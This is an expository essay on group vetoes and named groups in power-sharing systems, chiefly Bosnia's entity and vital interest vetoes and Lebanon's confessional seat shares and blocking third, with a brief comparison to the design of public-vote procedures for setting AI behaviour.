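# Who Gets a Veto: Named Groups and Frozen Identities in Lebanon, Bosnia and AI Decision Procedures

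## Group vetoes and the question of who is named to hold them

A group veto lets a group or its representatives block a decision that a majority supports. Countries split along ethnic, religious or linguistic lines use such vetoes to reassure communities that expect to lose most votes. Belgium, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Burundi, Lebanon and Northern Ireland all have some version. The rules often identify which groups are entitled to a share of power or a veto, and these are known as named groups. Bosnia's constitution names three peoples, while Lebanon's political settlement names a longer list of religious communities. Critics say that naming groups hardens identities and shuts out citizens who fit none of them. The same choice of whether to name groups has come up in the design of procedures that collect people's views to decide how an AI system behaves.

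### The minority that always loses

If a country has two communities, one with 60 percent of the voters and the other with 40, and everyone votes for a party from their own community, a perfectly proportional system gives those parties 60 and 40 of parliament's 100 seats. If parliament then votes on fifty bills that divide the communities, the smaller one loses all fifty, even though nobody cheated. A new election changes nothing, because the voters do not switch sides. Even with 49 seats, the smaller community would still lose every vote.

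In a parliament with sixty members from one community and forty from another, a rule might require any bill on language or schools to win a majority of the members from each community. A majority of the forty is 21, so if twenty of them withhold their votes, they can stop a bill that the other eighty members support. Each community can block changes but cannot pass its own bills alone, so the minority's school bill fails if thirty of the sixty withhold their votes.

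A majoritarian can call the outcome equal because every vote in the first version of this parliament counted the same. Abizadeh, in *Counter-Majoritarian Democracy*, argues that this view overlooks the power of numbers and so cannot explain the inequality that members of persistent minorities face. The economist Sir Arthur Lewis, who advised West African governments in the 1950s and 1960s, made an earlier form of this objection. He held that democracy primarily means that everyone affected by a decision has a chance to take part in making it, and only secondarily that the majority's will prevails. A system that shuts the losers out of government carries out the majority's will but violates democracy's primary meaning.

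The political scientist Arend Lijphart (2012), in *The Consensus Model of Democracy*, takes up Lewis's argument but grants that majority rule has a good defence where parties alternate in office, since today's minority can govern after the next election. It also has one where the parties are close on policy, since the losers can then live with what the winners do, even for as long as the British Labour Party's eighteen years in opposition from 1979. Neither condition held in Northern Ireland. The Unionist party, which represented the Protestant majority, won every election and formed every government there between 1921 and 1972. Catholic protests in the late 1960s grew into a civil war, and London imposed direct rule.

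That history is evidence that permanent exclusion is dangerous, though the danger can take a long time to show. Lijphart (2002) acknowledges in *The Evolution of Consociational Theory and Consociational Practices, 1965-2000* that majority control kept the peace in Northern Ireland for about four decades. The case also doesn't show whether a veto would have prevented the war. But the danger of permanent exclusion is fairly uncontroversial. Even Donald Horowitz (2014), among the best-known critics of Lijphart's remedies, observes in *Ethnic Power Sharing* that an ethnic party with a majority can dominate minorities "seemingly in perpetuity". He and other centripetalists prefer electoral rules that reward moderate politicians for seeking votes outside their own group.

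A fixed majority can win every vote whether or not it is an ethnic group. In an example from *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023), a bloc of 51 percent that votes alike in every round decides 100 percent of the issues. Theorists of "perpetual voting", in which the same voters make a long series of decisions, have worked out remedies that involve no veto. *Optimal bounds for dissatisfaction in perpetual voting* (2025) gives the example of friends who go out together every week and, under simple majority voting, always end up at the pizza place. If each person's vote is instead weighted by how often that person has been disappointed, and the option with the most weight wins, a suitable choice of weights sends the friends for pizza five times out of eight and for curry three times.

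Taking turns like this gives a minority a fair share of victories but doesn't let it choose which ones. A community could win 40 percent of the votes held in parliament and still lose the one that closes its schools. Vetoes are for cases like this, which affect what the literature calls vital interests. O'Flynn and Russell (2025), in *Veto Rights in Power-Sharing Democracies*, define these as interests that a community considers basic to its identity, such as language or religion, or fundamental to its members' life chances, such as housing or employment.

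### Consociation and its four devices

Lijphart made the veto part of a larger scheme called consociation, a system in which the main groups of a divided society govern jointly, with shares of office, some self-rule and often vetoes. The word goes back to the jurist Johannes Althusius, who used the Latin *consociatio* in 1603. In a prize lecture, Lijphart (1998), in *Consensus and Consensus Democracy*, listed four devices that recur wherever leaders have set up such a system:

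- **Joint government.** The cabinet includes representatives of all the important rival groups. Belgium's constitution, for instance, requires equal numbers of French-speaking and Dutch-speaking ministers, with the possible exception of the prime minister.
- **Proportionality.** Groups receive parliamentary seats and public appointments roughly according to their size.
- **Group self-rule.** Each group runs as many of its own affairs as possible, which keeps a good many quarrels out of the national parliament.
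- **Mutual veto.** Each group can block decisions on the most vital matters, by a formal rule or an informal understanding.

Self-rule reduces the number of decisions the groups must make together, and proportionality gives each group its share of the votes on those decisions. The veto covers the ones a group would still lose with its fair share of the votes.

Lewis had deduced much the same model from what divided societies seemed to need, without citing a working example. Lijphart and the other early theorists instead generalised from countries that already governed themselves this way: the Netherlands, Belgium, Switzerland, Austria and Lebanon. Because the theory is partly based on Lebanon, the country's early decades cannot also serve as an independent test of it. Bishara (2018), in *On the Development of the Concept of Consociational Democracy*, makes the related complaint that practical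 bargains came first and theorists later treated them as a model for everyone. Bishara adds that some of those bargains produced something closer to a cartel of elites than a democracy.

Lijphart is impressed by how often politicians reinvented power-sharing without knowing of earlier cases, and takes this as a sign of its compelling logic. Horowitz's figures are less encouraging. Between 1980 and 2010, 78 countries in the most conflict-prone regions had at least one serious ethnic conflict incident, but only about 20 of them agreed on or practised any interethnic power-sharing in central government. This count used a generous definition, which required only one power-sharing device and excluded only deals meant to be temporary. Many of the agreements collapsed at once, never took effect or lasted less than three years. Nine proved durable, and Horowitz credits four to six with a reasonable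 degree of sustained power-sharing.

Scholars also disagree about whether the veto belongs in the definition of consociation. Lijphart came to rank the veto and proportionality as secondary characteristics, behind joint government and self-rule. Stojanović (2018) notes in *Political marginalization of "Others" in consociational regimes* that Brendan O'Leary, another leading defender of consociation, treats the veto as a "contingent feature", meaning that it often accompanies the essential features but a system can be consociational without it. O'Leary's encyclopedia entry, *Democracy, Consociational*, lists three necessary features and reserves vetoes for "fully fledged" consociations. If O'Leary is right, one can object to vetoes for named groups and still favour sharing power.

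### Which groups, which members, which spokesmen

Any veto needs a holder, a scope and an effect, the three design questions in Haymond (2020), *Minority Vetoes in Consociational Legislatures*. The holder of a president's veto is obvious. An individual right, such as a defendant's right to a lawyer, is nearly as simple. Every defendant has it and can claim it in person, and no official has to establish what kind of person the defendant is. But before a community can veto anything, somebody has to decide which groups hold the power, who belongs to them and who speaks for them.

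Belgium gives only two of its three official language groups a veto over laws on the powers of the language communities. These laws need separate majorities of the Dutch-speaking and French-speaking members in each house. German speakers have no such veto, although they have their own community parliament. Haymond points out that parties who have just been fighting may not trust a vaguely worded guarantee, and that a rule that names them is easier to believe. But smaller groups that are not named may have no way to protect themselves. A drafter can avoid naming groups by setting a numerical threshold instead. Self-determined (liberal) consociations take this approach and give power to whatever groups emerge from elections, while predetermined (corporate) ones fix the groups in advance.

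Assigning people to groups becomes difficult when someone refuses to belong to one. In the Italian province of South Tyrol, public posts go to German, Italian and Ladin speakers in proportion to their numbers, and in the censuses of 1981, 1991 and 2001 residents had to declare which group they belonged to. Alex Langer led a movement of "ethnic objectors" who refused. He lost a teaching job at a public school in 1981 and, in 1995, after serving in the European Parliament, could not stand for mayor of the provincial capital. The authorities relaxed the system somewhat in 2005. South Tyrol is prosperous and part of a stable democracy, so the difficulty can arise without a recent war.

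Political parties usually speak for the groups that hold vetoes, and a party has interests of its own. In Northern Ireland's Assembly, thirty members can use a petition of concern to demand a vote that needs support from both communities. O'Flynn and Russell examined the 159 petitions from 1998 to 2017. Thirteen concerned justice matters and nine the Irish language, which are plausible vital interests in that setting, but nineteen concerned welfare reform, five same-sex marriage and two abortion. The Democratic Unionist Party tabled the abortion petitions, and its former leader Arlene Foster has said that some Irish nationalists planned to vote for the party because of its stance on abortion. It is therefore hard to see opposition to abortion as a vital interest of unionists as a community. Sorting petitions by subject is a rough method, since a welfare cut could affect one community more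 than the other. But the evidence on abortion does not depend on that method, and in that case the party seems to have used its community's veto for its own programme.

### The settlements in Lebanon and Bosnia

Lebanon's arrangement dates from the National Pact of 1943, an unwritten understanding between Christian and Muslim leaders as the country left French rule. It divided power among confessions, which are state-recognised religious communities such as Maronite Christians, Sunni and Shia Muslims, and Druze. Michel Chiha, in a 1947 passage cited by Bishara, compared the confessions to Swiss cantons, but based on religious law instead of territory. The system broke down in 1975 in a long civil war, which ended with the Taif agreement of 1989. The agreement revised the shares of power. Parliament now has 128 seats, half for Christians and half for Muslims, divided further among eleven confessions,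 according to Bogaards (2019), in *Consociationalism and Centripetalism*. The agreement also provided for a future lower house without confessional seats and a senate in which the confessions would sit. At least on paper, then, the negotiators at Taif did not regard the naming of groups in the lower house as permanent.

Bosnia and Herzegovina was a republic of Yugoslavia until 1992, when it declared independence and war broke out. Bosniaks, who are mostly Muslim, fought Serbs, who are mostly Orthodox, and for part of the war also Croats, who are mostly Catholic. American diplomats brokered a peace agreement in Dayton, Ohio, in 1995, which included a new constitution. The constitution kept Bosnia as one state with two main territorial units, called entities, which are the Federation of Bosnia and Herzegovina and Republika Srpska. It also named Bosniaks, Croats and Serbs as constituent peoples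 and classed everyone else as Others. Stojanović includes among the Others Roma and Jews, children of mixed marriages who will not choose between their parents' groups, and people who simply call themselves Bosnians. A separate law recognises seventeen national minorities but does not make any of them a constituent people.

Horowitz would expect the groups on such lists to be those that could refuse to settle without a guarantee. He argues that majorities want majority rule and accept limits on it only when they are temporarily weak, often after prolonged violence. That fits Dayton and Taif better than the Pact of 1943, which preceded Lebanon's civil war by more than thirty years. It also suggests that a list of named groups reflects the balance of power when the agreement was signed, and may not match the groups that citizens would choose for themselves a generation later.

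### Two charges against naming

Critics say that naming groups freezes identities. Stojanović quotes the political theorist Anne Phillips, who argues that consociation gives individuals an incentive to stay attached to their group. If people gain office through their group, politicians will campaign inside it, and citizens who drift away from it will lose influence. O'Leary answers that identities based on nationality, language or religion tend to last once they have formed, whether or not a constitution mentions them, and that critics are too optimistic about dissolving them.

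The dispute is about ossification, the hardening of group categories and their political importance beyond what would have happened without the rule that names them. This is hard to prove. Showing that Bosnians vote along ethnic lines after Dayton is not enough, because three years of war would probably have left them doing so under any constitution. O'Leary doubts that evidence will ever settle the wider dispute over consociation. He may be right, but some comparisons are more informative than others, and it matters whether the categories were already rigid before anyone wrote them into law.

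The other charge is that naming groups excludes people outside them. Checking this doesn't require guessing what would have happened without the naming, because the exclusion is often written into the rules, as the European Court of Human Rights found for Bosnia in *Sejdić and Finci* (2009). Addressing one charge can make the other worse. Adding the Roma to a list of named groups would make the list less exclusive, but it would also extend the practice that supposedly freezes identities, and it would do nothing for a citizen who doesn't want to belong to any group.

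Designers of AI procedures face the same decisions. Some procedures ask members of the public to vote on statements about how an AI system should behave, and use the results to set its rules. Under simple majority voting, a bloc of 51 percent could decide every statement, which is a reason to give smaller groups a veto. The designer must then choose the groups, which might be nations, religions, language communities or clusters that software finds in the votes themselves. A person or an algorithm must assign each participant to a group. Since millions of people cannot all take part, a sample of members, an organisation or even a model has to represent the rest. Researchers already study the use of models for this. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* considers models that vote on a person's behalf by predicting that person's preferences, and *Artificial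 Delegates Resolve Fairness Issues in Perpetual Voting with Partial Turnout* (2025) proposes artificial delegates for votes in which only some people take part. AI designers usually don't face an armed party that refuses to sign without a guarantee, so they need some other reason to name groups.

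## Bosnia and Herzegovina: how the vetoes work and what they have blocked

Bosnia's state parliament has two main vetoes. Entity voting lets members from either of the country's two entities stop a bill without giving a reason. The vital interest veto lets delegates of any of the three constituent peoples stop a bill by claiming that it would harm their people, but the Constitutional Court can reject the claim. Members used entity voting more than 150 times in the parliament's first decade and the vital interest veto only four times.

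### Entity voting

Article IV of the *Constitution of Bosnia and Herzegovina* (English text from the Office of the High Representative) creates two chambers, and both must approve every law. Voters directly elect the 42 members of the House of Representatives, 28 in the Federation and 14 in Republika Srpska. The House of Peoples has 15 delegates. The Bosniak and Croat delegates in the Federation's own upper house pick five Bosniaks and five Croats, and Republika Srpska's National Assembly picks five Serbs.

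In each chamber a bill needs a majority of those present and voting. Members must also make their "best efforts" to ensure that this majority includes at least a third of the votes from each entity. In the lower house that means ten votes from the Federation and five from Republika Srpska. In *The Dayton Concept of Performing Legislative and Other Functions*, Begić gives the example of a bill that wins all 28 votes from the Federation and four from Republika Srpska. It has 32 of 42 votes, or 76 percent, but fails the first round because it is one vote short in Republika Srpska. The chambers' rules of procedure measure the third against all of an entity's members, so staying away has the same effect as voting no.

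The chair and two deputy chairs, who are always one Bosniak, one Croat and one Serb, then have three days to try to reach agreement. Under the rules of procedure, if all three agree, the law counts as adopted and the chamber is only notified.

If they don't agree, the chamber votes again under a more lenient rule. A simple majority is now enough, unless two-thirds or more of the members from one entity vote against. For Republika Srpska's 14 members, that means ten votes. Begić's bill with 32 supporters therefore fails if all ten remaining members vote no, but it passes the chamber if even one of them abstains or stays at home. The same fractions give these thresholds in the two chambers:

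| Chamber and entity | Members | Votes in favour needed in the first round | Votes against that block in the second round |
|---|---|---|---|
| House of Representatives, Federation | 28 | 10 | 19 |
| House of Representatives, Republika Srpska | 14 | 5 | 10 |
| House of Peoples, Federation | 10 | 4 | 7 |
| House of Peoples, Republika Srpska | 5 | 2 | 4 |

This veto formally protects territories, but Bosniaks and Serbs can each use it as their own. The Parliamentary Assembly of Bosnia and Herzegovina's *Neautorizirani transkript radionice „Reforma izbornog sustava i partijske strategije“* (2010), an unofficial transcript of a workshop for members of parliament, includes a breakdown of the lower house by the Bosniak politician Alma Čolo. Bosniaks then held 21 of the Federation's 28 seats, and Serbs held 12 of Republika Srpska's 14. Each group had enough members to block a bill alone, and Čolo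 called the result ethnic voting. Croats had too few members to do the same. Martin Raguž, a Croat participant, complained that Serbs had a double veto while his own people had no equal protection.

The imbalance is greater in the upper house. Neither the five Bosniaks nor the five Croats can reach the Federation's threshold of seven without votes from the other group. The five delegates from Republika Srpska are all Serbs, and four of them can block any law.

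### The vital interest veto

The House of Peoples has five Bosniak, five Croat and five Serb delegates. Any three delegates from the same people can declare a proposed decision destructive of that people's vital interest. The proposal then needs a majority of each people's delegates to pass. If all fifteen vote, three delegates from one people can therefore block a bill that the other twelve support.

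Delegates from another people can dispute the declaration if three of their five agree, the same threshold again. The chair then convenes a commission of one Bosniak, one Croat and one Serb. If the commission can't resolve the dispute within five days, it goes to the Constitutional Court, which must review it quickly "for procedural regularity".

The Court has ruled on whether a measure violates a vital interest, although that phrase suggests it would check only whether the delegates had followed the right steps. *Of veto players and entity-voting* (Bahtić-Kunrath 2011) describes a case from May 2008, when the Bosniak delegates invoked the veto against a non-binding resolution that asked the government to draft a law allowing a Croat public broadcaster. The Court ruled that the resolution did not violate a vital Bosniak interest. The defeat probably discouraged other delegates from invoking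 the veto.

The constitution doesn't define a vital interest, so delegates can claim that almost any subject affects one. The political scientist Florian Bieber told the 2010 workshop that a definition would help, and pointed to the one the Federation adopted in 2002. Even without a definition, delegates have to make a claim that others can contest, while members who use entity voting make no claim for a court to assess.

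The Serb delegates can choose between the two vetoes. Three of them can invoke a vital interest, and four can block a bill through entity voting. According to Begić, they have never used the vital interest veto. Entity voting takes one more vote, but they don't have to give a reason or risk losing in court.

Each member of Bosnia's three-member presidency has a related veto. A member outvoted by the other two has three days to declare the decision destructive of a vital interest of the entity that elected that member. A Serb member's objection goes to Republika Srpska's National Assembly, and a Bosniak or Croat member's goes to their people's delegates in the Federation's upper house. The decision does not take effect if two-thirds of the assembly or the delegates confirm the objection within ten days.

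### Blocking a session by staying away

Delegates can also stop the House of Peoples from meeting. Its quorum is nine, including at least three delegates from each people, so three delegates from any one people can prevent a session by staying away, even if the other twelve attend. Németh and Hispán (2025) describe this as a de facto veto in their report for the Council of Europe, *The functioning of democratic institutions in Bosnia and Herzegovina*. The largest Serb party and the largest Croat party each had the three delegates needed to block a session. On 3 November 2025, during the rapporteurs' visit to Sarajevo, three Croat delegates stayed away and the house had to postpone its session.

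The lower house had a similar quorum rule until 2007. One group's absence could stop proceedings even when half of the members were present (Szabó 2022, *Ethnic conciliation in parliaments*). The High Representative, an international official who oversees the peace agreement and can impose laws, abolished the rule as part of a wider package of procedural changes. The package angered Serb politicians so much that Nikola Špirić, who chaired Bosnia's government, resigned.

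### The vaccine laws of 2021

In early 2021 Bosnia needed to change its public procurement and medicines laws to buy Covid-19 vaccines urgently. The House of Representatives passed both bills on 25 February by 30 votes to none. The bills met the entity requirement, so at least five members from Republika Srpska must have voted for each.

The House of Peoples took up the bills on 2 March and agreed to use an urgent procedure. Nine delegates, all from the Federation, voted for the bills. Four delegates, all from Republika Srpska, voted against, and one abstained. The bills had a majority, but they needed two votes from Republika Srpska and had none. The result was the same in the second round on 8 April. Four of Republika Srpska's five delegates, or 80 percent, voted no. This was above the two-thirds limit, so the bills failed. If one of the four had abstained, the share would have dropped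 to 60 percent and the bills would have passed.

Begić considers this an abuse of entity voting, because the bills didn't endanger either entity. He is a law professor in Tuzla, but he has also sat in parliament for the opposition and is a party to a case against entity voting at the European Court of Human Rights. The lower house votes support him here, since Republika Srpska's own members would hardly have backed the bills without a single vote against if the bills had obviously threatened their entity. The four delegates in the upper house may have seen a problem that their colleagues missed, but entity voting didn't require them to explain it.

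### How many laws the vetoes have blocked

Entity voting blocked 156 laws from 1997 to 2007, according to the fullest count, a study by Kasim Trnka and colleagues that the Konrad Adenauer Foundation published in 2009. Members from Republika Srpska blocked 136 of them, or 87 percent, and members from the Federation blocked 20.

Begić, citing this study, writes that the vetoes blocked 59.9 percent of reform laws, but this appears to use the wrong denominator. Bieber gave the 2010 workshop the totals from a foundation study, which other participants identified as the Konrad Adenauer one. Parliament had adopted 279 laws and failed to adopt 260. The 156 blocked laws are 60 percent of the 260 that failed, but only 29 percent of the 539 that parliament considered. Entity voting was therefore the main reason that laws failed.

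Slavko Jovičić, a Serb deputy, told Bieber his data were wrong. Raguž, who had attended the presentation of the foundation's findings, considered them credible. Bieber was willing to debate the exact number, but not whether Bosnia's procedure was unusually complicated.

Bahtić-Kunrath examined the bills that parliament adopted and rejected in its 2006–2010 term, apart from two missing sessions in each house. Most of the rejected bills failed at the first reading because of entity voting. Laws that Bosnia needed for its partnership with the European Union faced severe obstacles. Bahtić-Kunrath could not rank domestic laws by importance, so the study doesn't show whether members blocked major ones more often than minor ones. Its period overlaps with that of the earlier count, so adding the two would count some laws twice.

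Begić reports 55 blocked laws from December 2018 to mid-2021. That is about 22 a year, compared with about 14 a year between 1997 and 2007. Members may have voted on more bills, so the increase doesn't prove that they had become more obstructive. Németh and Hispán describe continuing deadlock in 2025 but don't count the laws it stopped.

These figures leave out bills that nobody introduced because a veto seemed certain. Szabó found that Bosnia's parliaments receive fewer bills than those of any other country in the Western Balkans, and blames ethnic conflict inside the state government. The figures also include some blocked bills that later became law. Dušanka Majkić, another Serb deputy at the workshop, said that sponsors had corrected the rejected laws and reintroduced them. The High Representative can also impose a law that parliament fails to pass, and imposed eight in September 2009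 alone.

### Do the vetoes prevent domination?

The case for some kind of veto is strong. Federation members hold two-thirds of the seats in both chambers, so without entity voting they could pass any law with no votes from Republika Srpska. In the 2013 census about half the population was Bosniak, 31 percent Serb and 16 percent Croat. If people voted along those lines, Serbs and Croats could become the permanent minorities that Lewis and Lijphart worried about. Bieber criticized entity voting but told the workshop that abolishing it was unrealistic and probably undesirable. He wanted to move it to the upper house and limit the subjects it covered.

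Jovičić offered a more specific defence, saying that every law that had fallen to entity voting was unconstitutional and that members from Republika Srpska were protecting the constitution, not obstructing the state. His argument has some basis, because the constitution leaves to the entities every power that it doesn't give to the state, so a state law can take over a subject that belongs to Republika Srpska. But the Constitutional Court decides whether a law is constitutional, and it doesn't review laws that never pass. Hazim Rančić, another participant, also disputed the claim. By his recollection, entity voting had stopped 30 or 32 laws that Bosnia needed for visa-free travel to the European Union, and the state's constitutional powers weren't the reason.

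Rančić's other example was the national anthem. A commission of Bosniaks, Croats and Serbs spent a year agreeing on lyrics, and the lower house approved them, but the House of Peoples voted them down. An anthem concerns a people's identity, so a group might reasonably want a veto over it, while it is much harder to find a vital interest in the vaccine bills. The vital interest veto would have suited the anthem, and the objectors would have had to say what was wrong with the words.

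Begić says that none of the 55 laws blocked between 2018 and 2021 affected the peoples' collective rights or the position of the entities. Begić is a litigant, so this is weak evidence, but government bills provide another test. According to Bahtić-Kunrath, when ministers vote on a matter that will go to parliament, the majority must normally include at least one Bosniak, one Croat and one Serb. A government bill has therefore usually won some support from each people before it reaches parliament. In the 2006–2010 term, the Serb ministers came from the party that governed Republika Srpska. A minister may misjudge what a people will accept, but a bill that a Serb minister supported is unlikely to be a plain case of other groups dominating the Serbs.

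Entity voting also favours politicians who want the state to do less. If parliament can't pass a law, the existing arrangement continues, and many powers stay with the entities. A party that wants a weak central state therefore has a reason to block even harmless bills. Bosniak parties have generally wanted a stronger state and gain less from a blocked law. This may partly explain the gap between 136 and 20, though it also matters that ten members from Republika Srpska can block a law in the lower house, whereas the Federation needs nineteen.

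The High Representative's power to impose laws may make vetoes less politically risky. Németh and Hispán describe this power as a "safety valve" for a system with too many ways to block decisions. A politician who expects the High Representative to impose an urgent law can refuse to vote for it and avoid some of the blame for the consequences. The rapporteurs therefore want to close the office only alongside reforms that make it easier to pass laws.

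Other countries give minorities narrower vetoes. Kosovo's constitution lists the subjects that need a separate majority among minority members, such as culture and local government. In Belgium, a large majority of one language group can ring an "alarm bell" if a bill would seriously damage relations between the communities. This suspends the bill while the government looks for a solution, but the bill can still pass. Szabó argues that Bosnia's unlimited vetoes do more to paralyse the state than these arrangements do. The comparison is limited because Belgium hasn't had a recent war, and Kosovo's parliament barely functioned from late 2013 to mid-2015 despite its list of subjects. Still, most of what is known about Bosnia's blocked laws suggests that a narrower veto could protect the Serbs from domination without letting four delegates stop a vaccine purchase.

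### The Others in the Federation's upper house

The Federation has its own House of Peoples. It includes Others, who can't sit in the state's upper house. It had 58 members until October 2022, when High Representative Christian Schmidt enlarged it to 80. Each constituent people now has 23 seats, up from 17, and the Others have 11, up from seven. The population figures below come from the 2013 census, as given in the European Stability Initiative's *Don't believe the Hype* (2018).

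| Group in the Federation | Population in 2013 | Seats since 2022 | People per seat | Vital interest veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bosniaks | 1,562,000 | 23 | 67,900 | Yes |
| Croats | 498,000 | 23 | 21,700 | Yes |
| Serbs | 57,000 | 23 | 2,500 | Yes |
| Others | 102,000 | 11 | 9,300 | No |

The veto works through the caucuses of the three peoples. In the procedure the European Stability Initiative described in 2018, the speaker and the speaker's two deputies were one Bosniak, one Croat and one Serb. Any two of them could declare that a bill affected a vital interest, and the bill then needed a majority in each people's caucus. One of them could also make the declaration alone, but needed the support of two-thirds of their own caucus and confirmation from the Federation's Constitutional Court.

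Delegates invoked this veto only 14 times between 1994 and 2013, 11 times for the Croats and three for the Bosniaks. The Court had to rule on six of them. Entity vetoes in the state parliament were far more common, which fits the idea that requiring reasons and outside review discourages casual use. But a veto can affect legislation without anyone invoking it. The largest Croat party, the HDZ, needed 12 of the 17 Croat seats to meet the two-thirds requirement. After the 2014 election it held 13, so other parties had to consult it even when it was not in the government.

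After the 2010 election the HDZ held only nine of those seats, so control of the veto depended on who filled the Croat caucus. At the time, the electoral rules guaranteed each of the Federation's ten cantons one Croat delegate. Goražde canton, where the 2013 census counted 24 Croats, elected a delegate from a small party outside the main Croat camp. The HDZ complained that this delegate did not represent Croat voters. The Constitutional Court struck down the guarantee in 2016, but a narrower provision remained in the Federation's constitution.

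The Others have votes but no such power. A simple majority in the enlarged house is 41, so their 11 delegates can decide a close vote. But if all 11 believed that a bill would harm the Roma, they could not force a separate vote among the Others, and the bill would pass by 69 votes to 11 if the three peoples' caucuses supported it. Twelve of the 23 Serb delegates could block a bill under the vital interest procedure, although the Federation had little more than half as many Serbs as Others in 2013.

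## Lebanon: fixed shares for religious communities and vetoes without a written rule

Lebanon's constitution guarantees Christians and Muslims half the seats in parliament each, but it gives no religious community a veto. The rest of the power-sharing arrangement depends on electoral law, custom and deals between party leaders. Yet the leaders of one or two communities have repeatedly paralysed a cabinet, kept the presidency vacant or kept a bill off parliament's agenda, mostly by using general rules on majorities, quorums and agendas that don't mention religious communities.

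### The division of seats and offices

Article 24 of the constitution requires the equal halves, and within each half the confessions are supposed to receive seats in proportion to their numbers. A table attached to the electoral law then assigns each of the 128 seats to a confession and a constituency. The International Foundation for Electoral Systems lists the totals in IFES's *Lebanon’s 2009 Parliamentary Elections* (2009), and they have not changed since:

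| Muslim confessions | Seats | Christian confessions | Seats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunni | 27 | Maronite | 34 |
| Shia | 27 | Greek Orthodox | 14 |
| Druze | 8 | Greek Catholic | 8 |
| Alawite | 2 | Armenian Orthodox | 5 |
| | | Armenian Catholic | 1 |
| | | Evangelical | 1 |
| | | Other minorities | 1 |
| **Total** | **64** | **Total** | **64** |

The state recognises 18 confessions, so the smallest ones have no seat of their own.

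A seat's confession limits who can stand for it, but voters of all confessions in a constituency choose among the same candidates under Article 2 of the 2017 electoral law (International IDEA, *Electoral system for national legislature*). A Maronite deputy from a mostly Muslim district may therefore owe the seat to Muslim voters. Christian parties dislike this, much as Bosnia's largest Croat party disliked the Croat delegate from Goražde. In 2008 they secured a return to the 1960 constituencies. The stated aim, according to IFES's *Lebanon’s 2017 Parliamentary Election Law* (2017), was to have mainly Christian districts elect the Christian deputies.

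The three highest offices also go to particular religious communities. The president is a Maronite, the prime minister a Sunni and the speaker of parliament a Shia. No article of the constitution requires this. *Political rights of religious communities*, a Law Library of Congress study, calls the whole system a "quasi federation" of religious groups. It adds that politicians made some of the later agreements outside the normal constitutional process and never fully wrote them into the constitution.

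### The census of 1932

The shares go back to the French authorities' 1932 census, the last official count of the population. It found six Christians for every five Muslims, according to *Religious Groups In Lebanon* (2009), and this ratio became the basis for dividing seats and public posts. The parliament elected in 1972 had 99 seats, 54 for Christians and 45 for Muslims. The Taif agreement replaced the ratio with an equal split in 1989.

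The ratio depended on who counted as Lebanese. The Monthly's *The Lebanese and Their Sects* gives 1,046,146 registered Lebanese in 1932, of whom 793,396 lived in the country and almost a quarter lived abroad. These emigrants were mainly Christian, and *Demography and Politics in Lebanon under the Mandate* treats them as important for explaining how politicians arrived at the ratios. Published results still differ. Annahar (2019) puts Christians at 58.7 percent of the population in 1932, while a ratio of six to five would make them about 54.5 percent. Rania Maktabi, whose 1999 study of the census is cited in The Nation's *In Lebanon, a Census Is Too Dangerous to Implement*, argued that the country's Muslim majority did not mainly develop over time. If she is right, the six-to-five formula favoured Christians from the start.

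Governments have avoided another count ever since. Country Studies, in an account that predates Taif, says this was deliberate because the balance between the confessions was "precarious and delicate". Maronites in particular feared that they would lose their privileges if a census proved there was a Muslim majority. Citizens in State's *Census of Residents*, a platform document from a secular opposition party, instead accuses the whole ruling class of avoiding a census to protect the system. Both explanations can be true. Sunnis and Shia hold 27 seats each, and a census would show which community is larger, so Muslim leaders also have something to lose.

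Recent estimates put Christians well below half. A report covered by Annahar gave them 30.6 percent of Lebanese nationals in 2019, and a researcher quoted in L'Orient Today's *Christians constitute 19.4 percent of Lebanon's population* estimated about 35 percent. At 30.6 percent, a proportional parliament would have 39 Christian deputies, 25 fewer than now. A census alone wouldn't remove those 25 seats, since Article 24 divides seats equally between Christians and Muslims regardless of population, but it would make the gap official and harder to defend. The state already knows roughly how many adults belong to each confession, because the voter rolls record each voter's confession. IFES has published the figures for each constituency.

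### How eleven ministers can stop a cabinet of thirty

Taif moved much of the Maronite president's power to the cabinet. Under Article 65, ministers try to reach a consensus and, if they fail, decide by a majority of those present. "Basic issues" need the votes of two-thirds of all ministers. These include constitutional amendments, electoral laws, the budget, war and peace, and senior appointments. Two-thirds of the ministers must also attend for the cabinet to meet, and under Article 69 the government falls if it loses more than a third of its members.

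In a cabinet of 30, the budget needs a two-thirds majority of 20, so eleven ministers can block it. The same eleven can prevent a meeting by staying away, or bring down the government by resigning. Lebanese politicians call such a group the "blocking third", although it takes one minister more than a third. In a cabinet of 24, the number is nine.

The crisis of 2006 began in November, when all five Shia ministers resigned from Prime Minister Fouad Siniora's cabinet of 24. The cabinet was about to approve plans for an international tribunal on the assassination of Rafik Hariri, a former prime minister. The five ministers represented Hezbollah, which has its own armed force and Iranian backing, and Amal, the party of the speaker, Nabih Berri. A Christian ally of the president also resigned. The six resignations were three short of the number needed to bring down the government, and the remaining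 ministers approved the tribunal.

But the losing side had other ways to block it. Its supporters camped in central Beirut for almost 18 months. Berri refused to convene parliament to ratify the tribunal agreement, and in 2007 the UN Security Council brought it into force without parliament's approval. The presidency fell vacant that November. When the cabinet moved against Hezbollah's private telephone network in May 2008, Hezbollah's fighters seized much of western Beirut.

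The parties settled the crisis in Doha, Qatar, later that month. They agreed on a cabinet of 30, with 16 ministers for the parliamentary majority, 11 for the opposition and three for a new president, which gave the opposition its blocking third. In the next cabinet the opposition had only 10 ministers of its own, but in January 2011 a minister from the president's share resigned with them in another dispute over the tribunal. The 11 resignations brought down the government of Saad Hariri, Rafik's son.

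The eleven ministers promised at Doha belonged to an alliance of parties that included Hezbollah, Amal and the largest Christian party in the opposition. Shia ministers usually hold about six of 30 posts, so they cannot reach the threshold without allies. Any eleven ministers can use the blocking third, whatever their confessions. The parties bargain over it anew each time they form a government, which is one reason the process can take months.

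### The coexistence clause and the speaker

Siniora's government still had enough ministers to continue, so its opponents turned to paragraph J of the constitution's preamble, which denies legitimacy to any authority that contradicts the "pact" of coexistence between the communities. They argued that a cabinet with no Shia ministers contradicted the pact. On their reading, a confession's leaders can make any government illegitimate by withdrawing all of the confession's ministers. No other part of the constitution comes as close to giving a named group a veto.

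But the clause doesn't define the pact or specify who decides whether a government has broken it. Article 19 gives the Constitutional Council power to review laws and settle election disputes, but not to judge a cabinet's make-up. Bosnia has a court that can reject a claim that a bill harms a people's vital interest. Lebanon had no court with a comparable power in 2006, so each side acted on its own reading. The cabinet went on meeting, and Berri treated its decisions as void.

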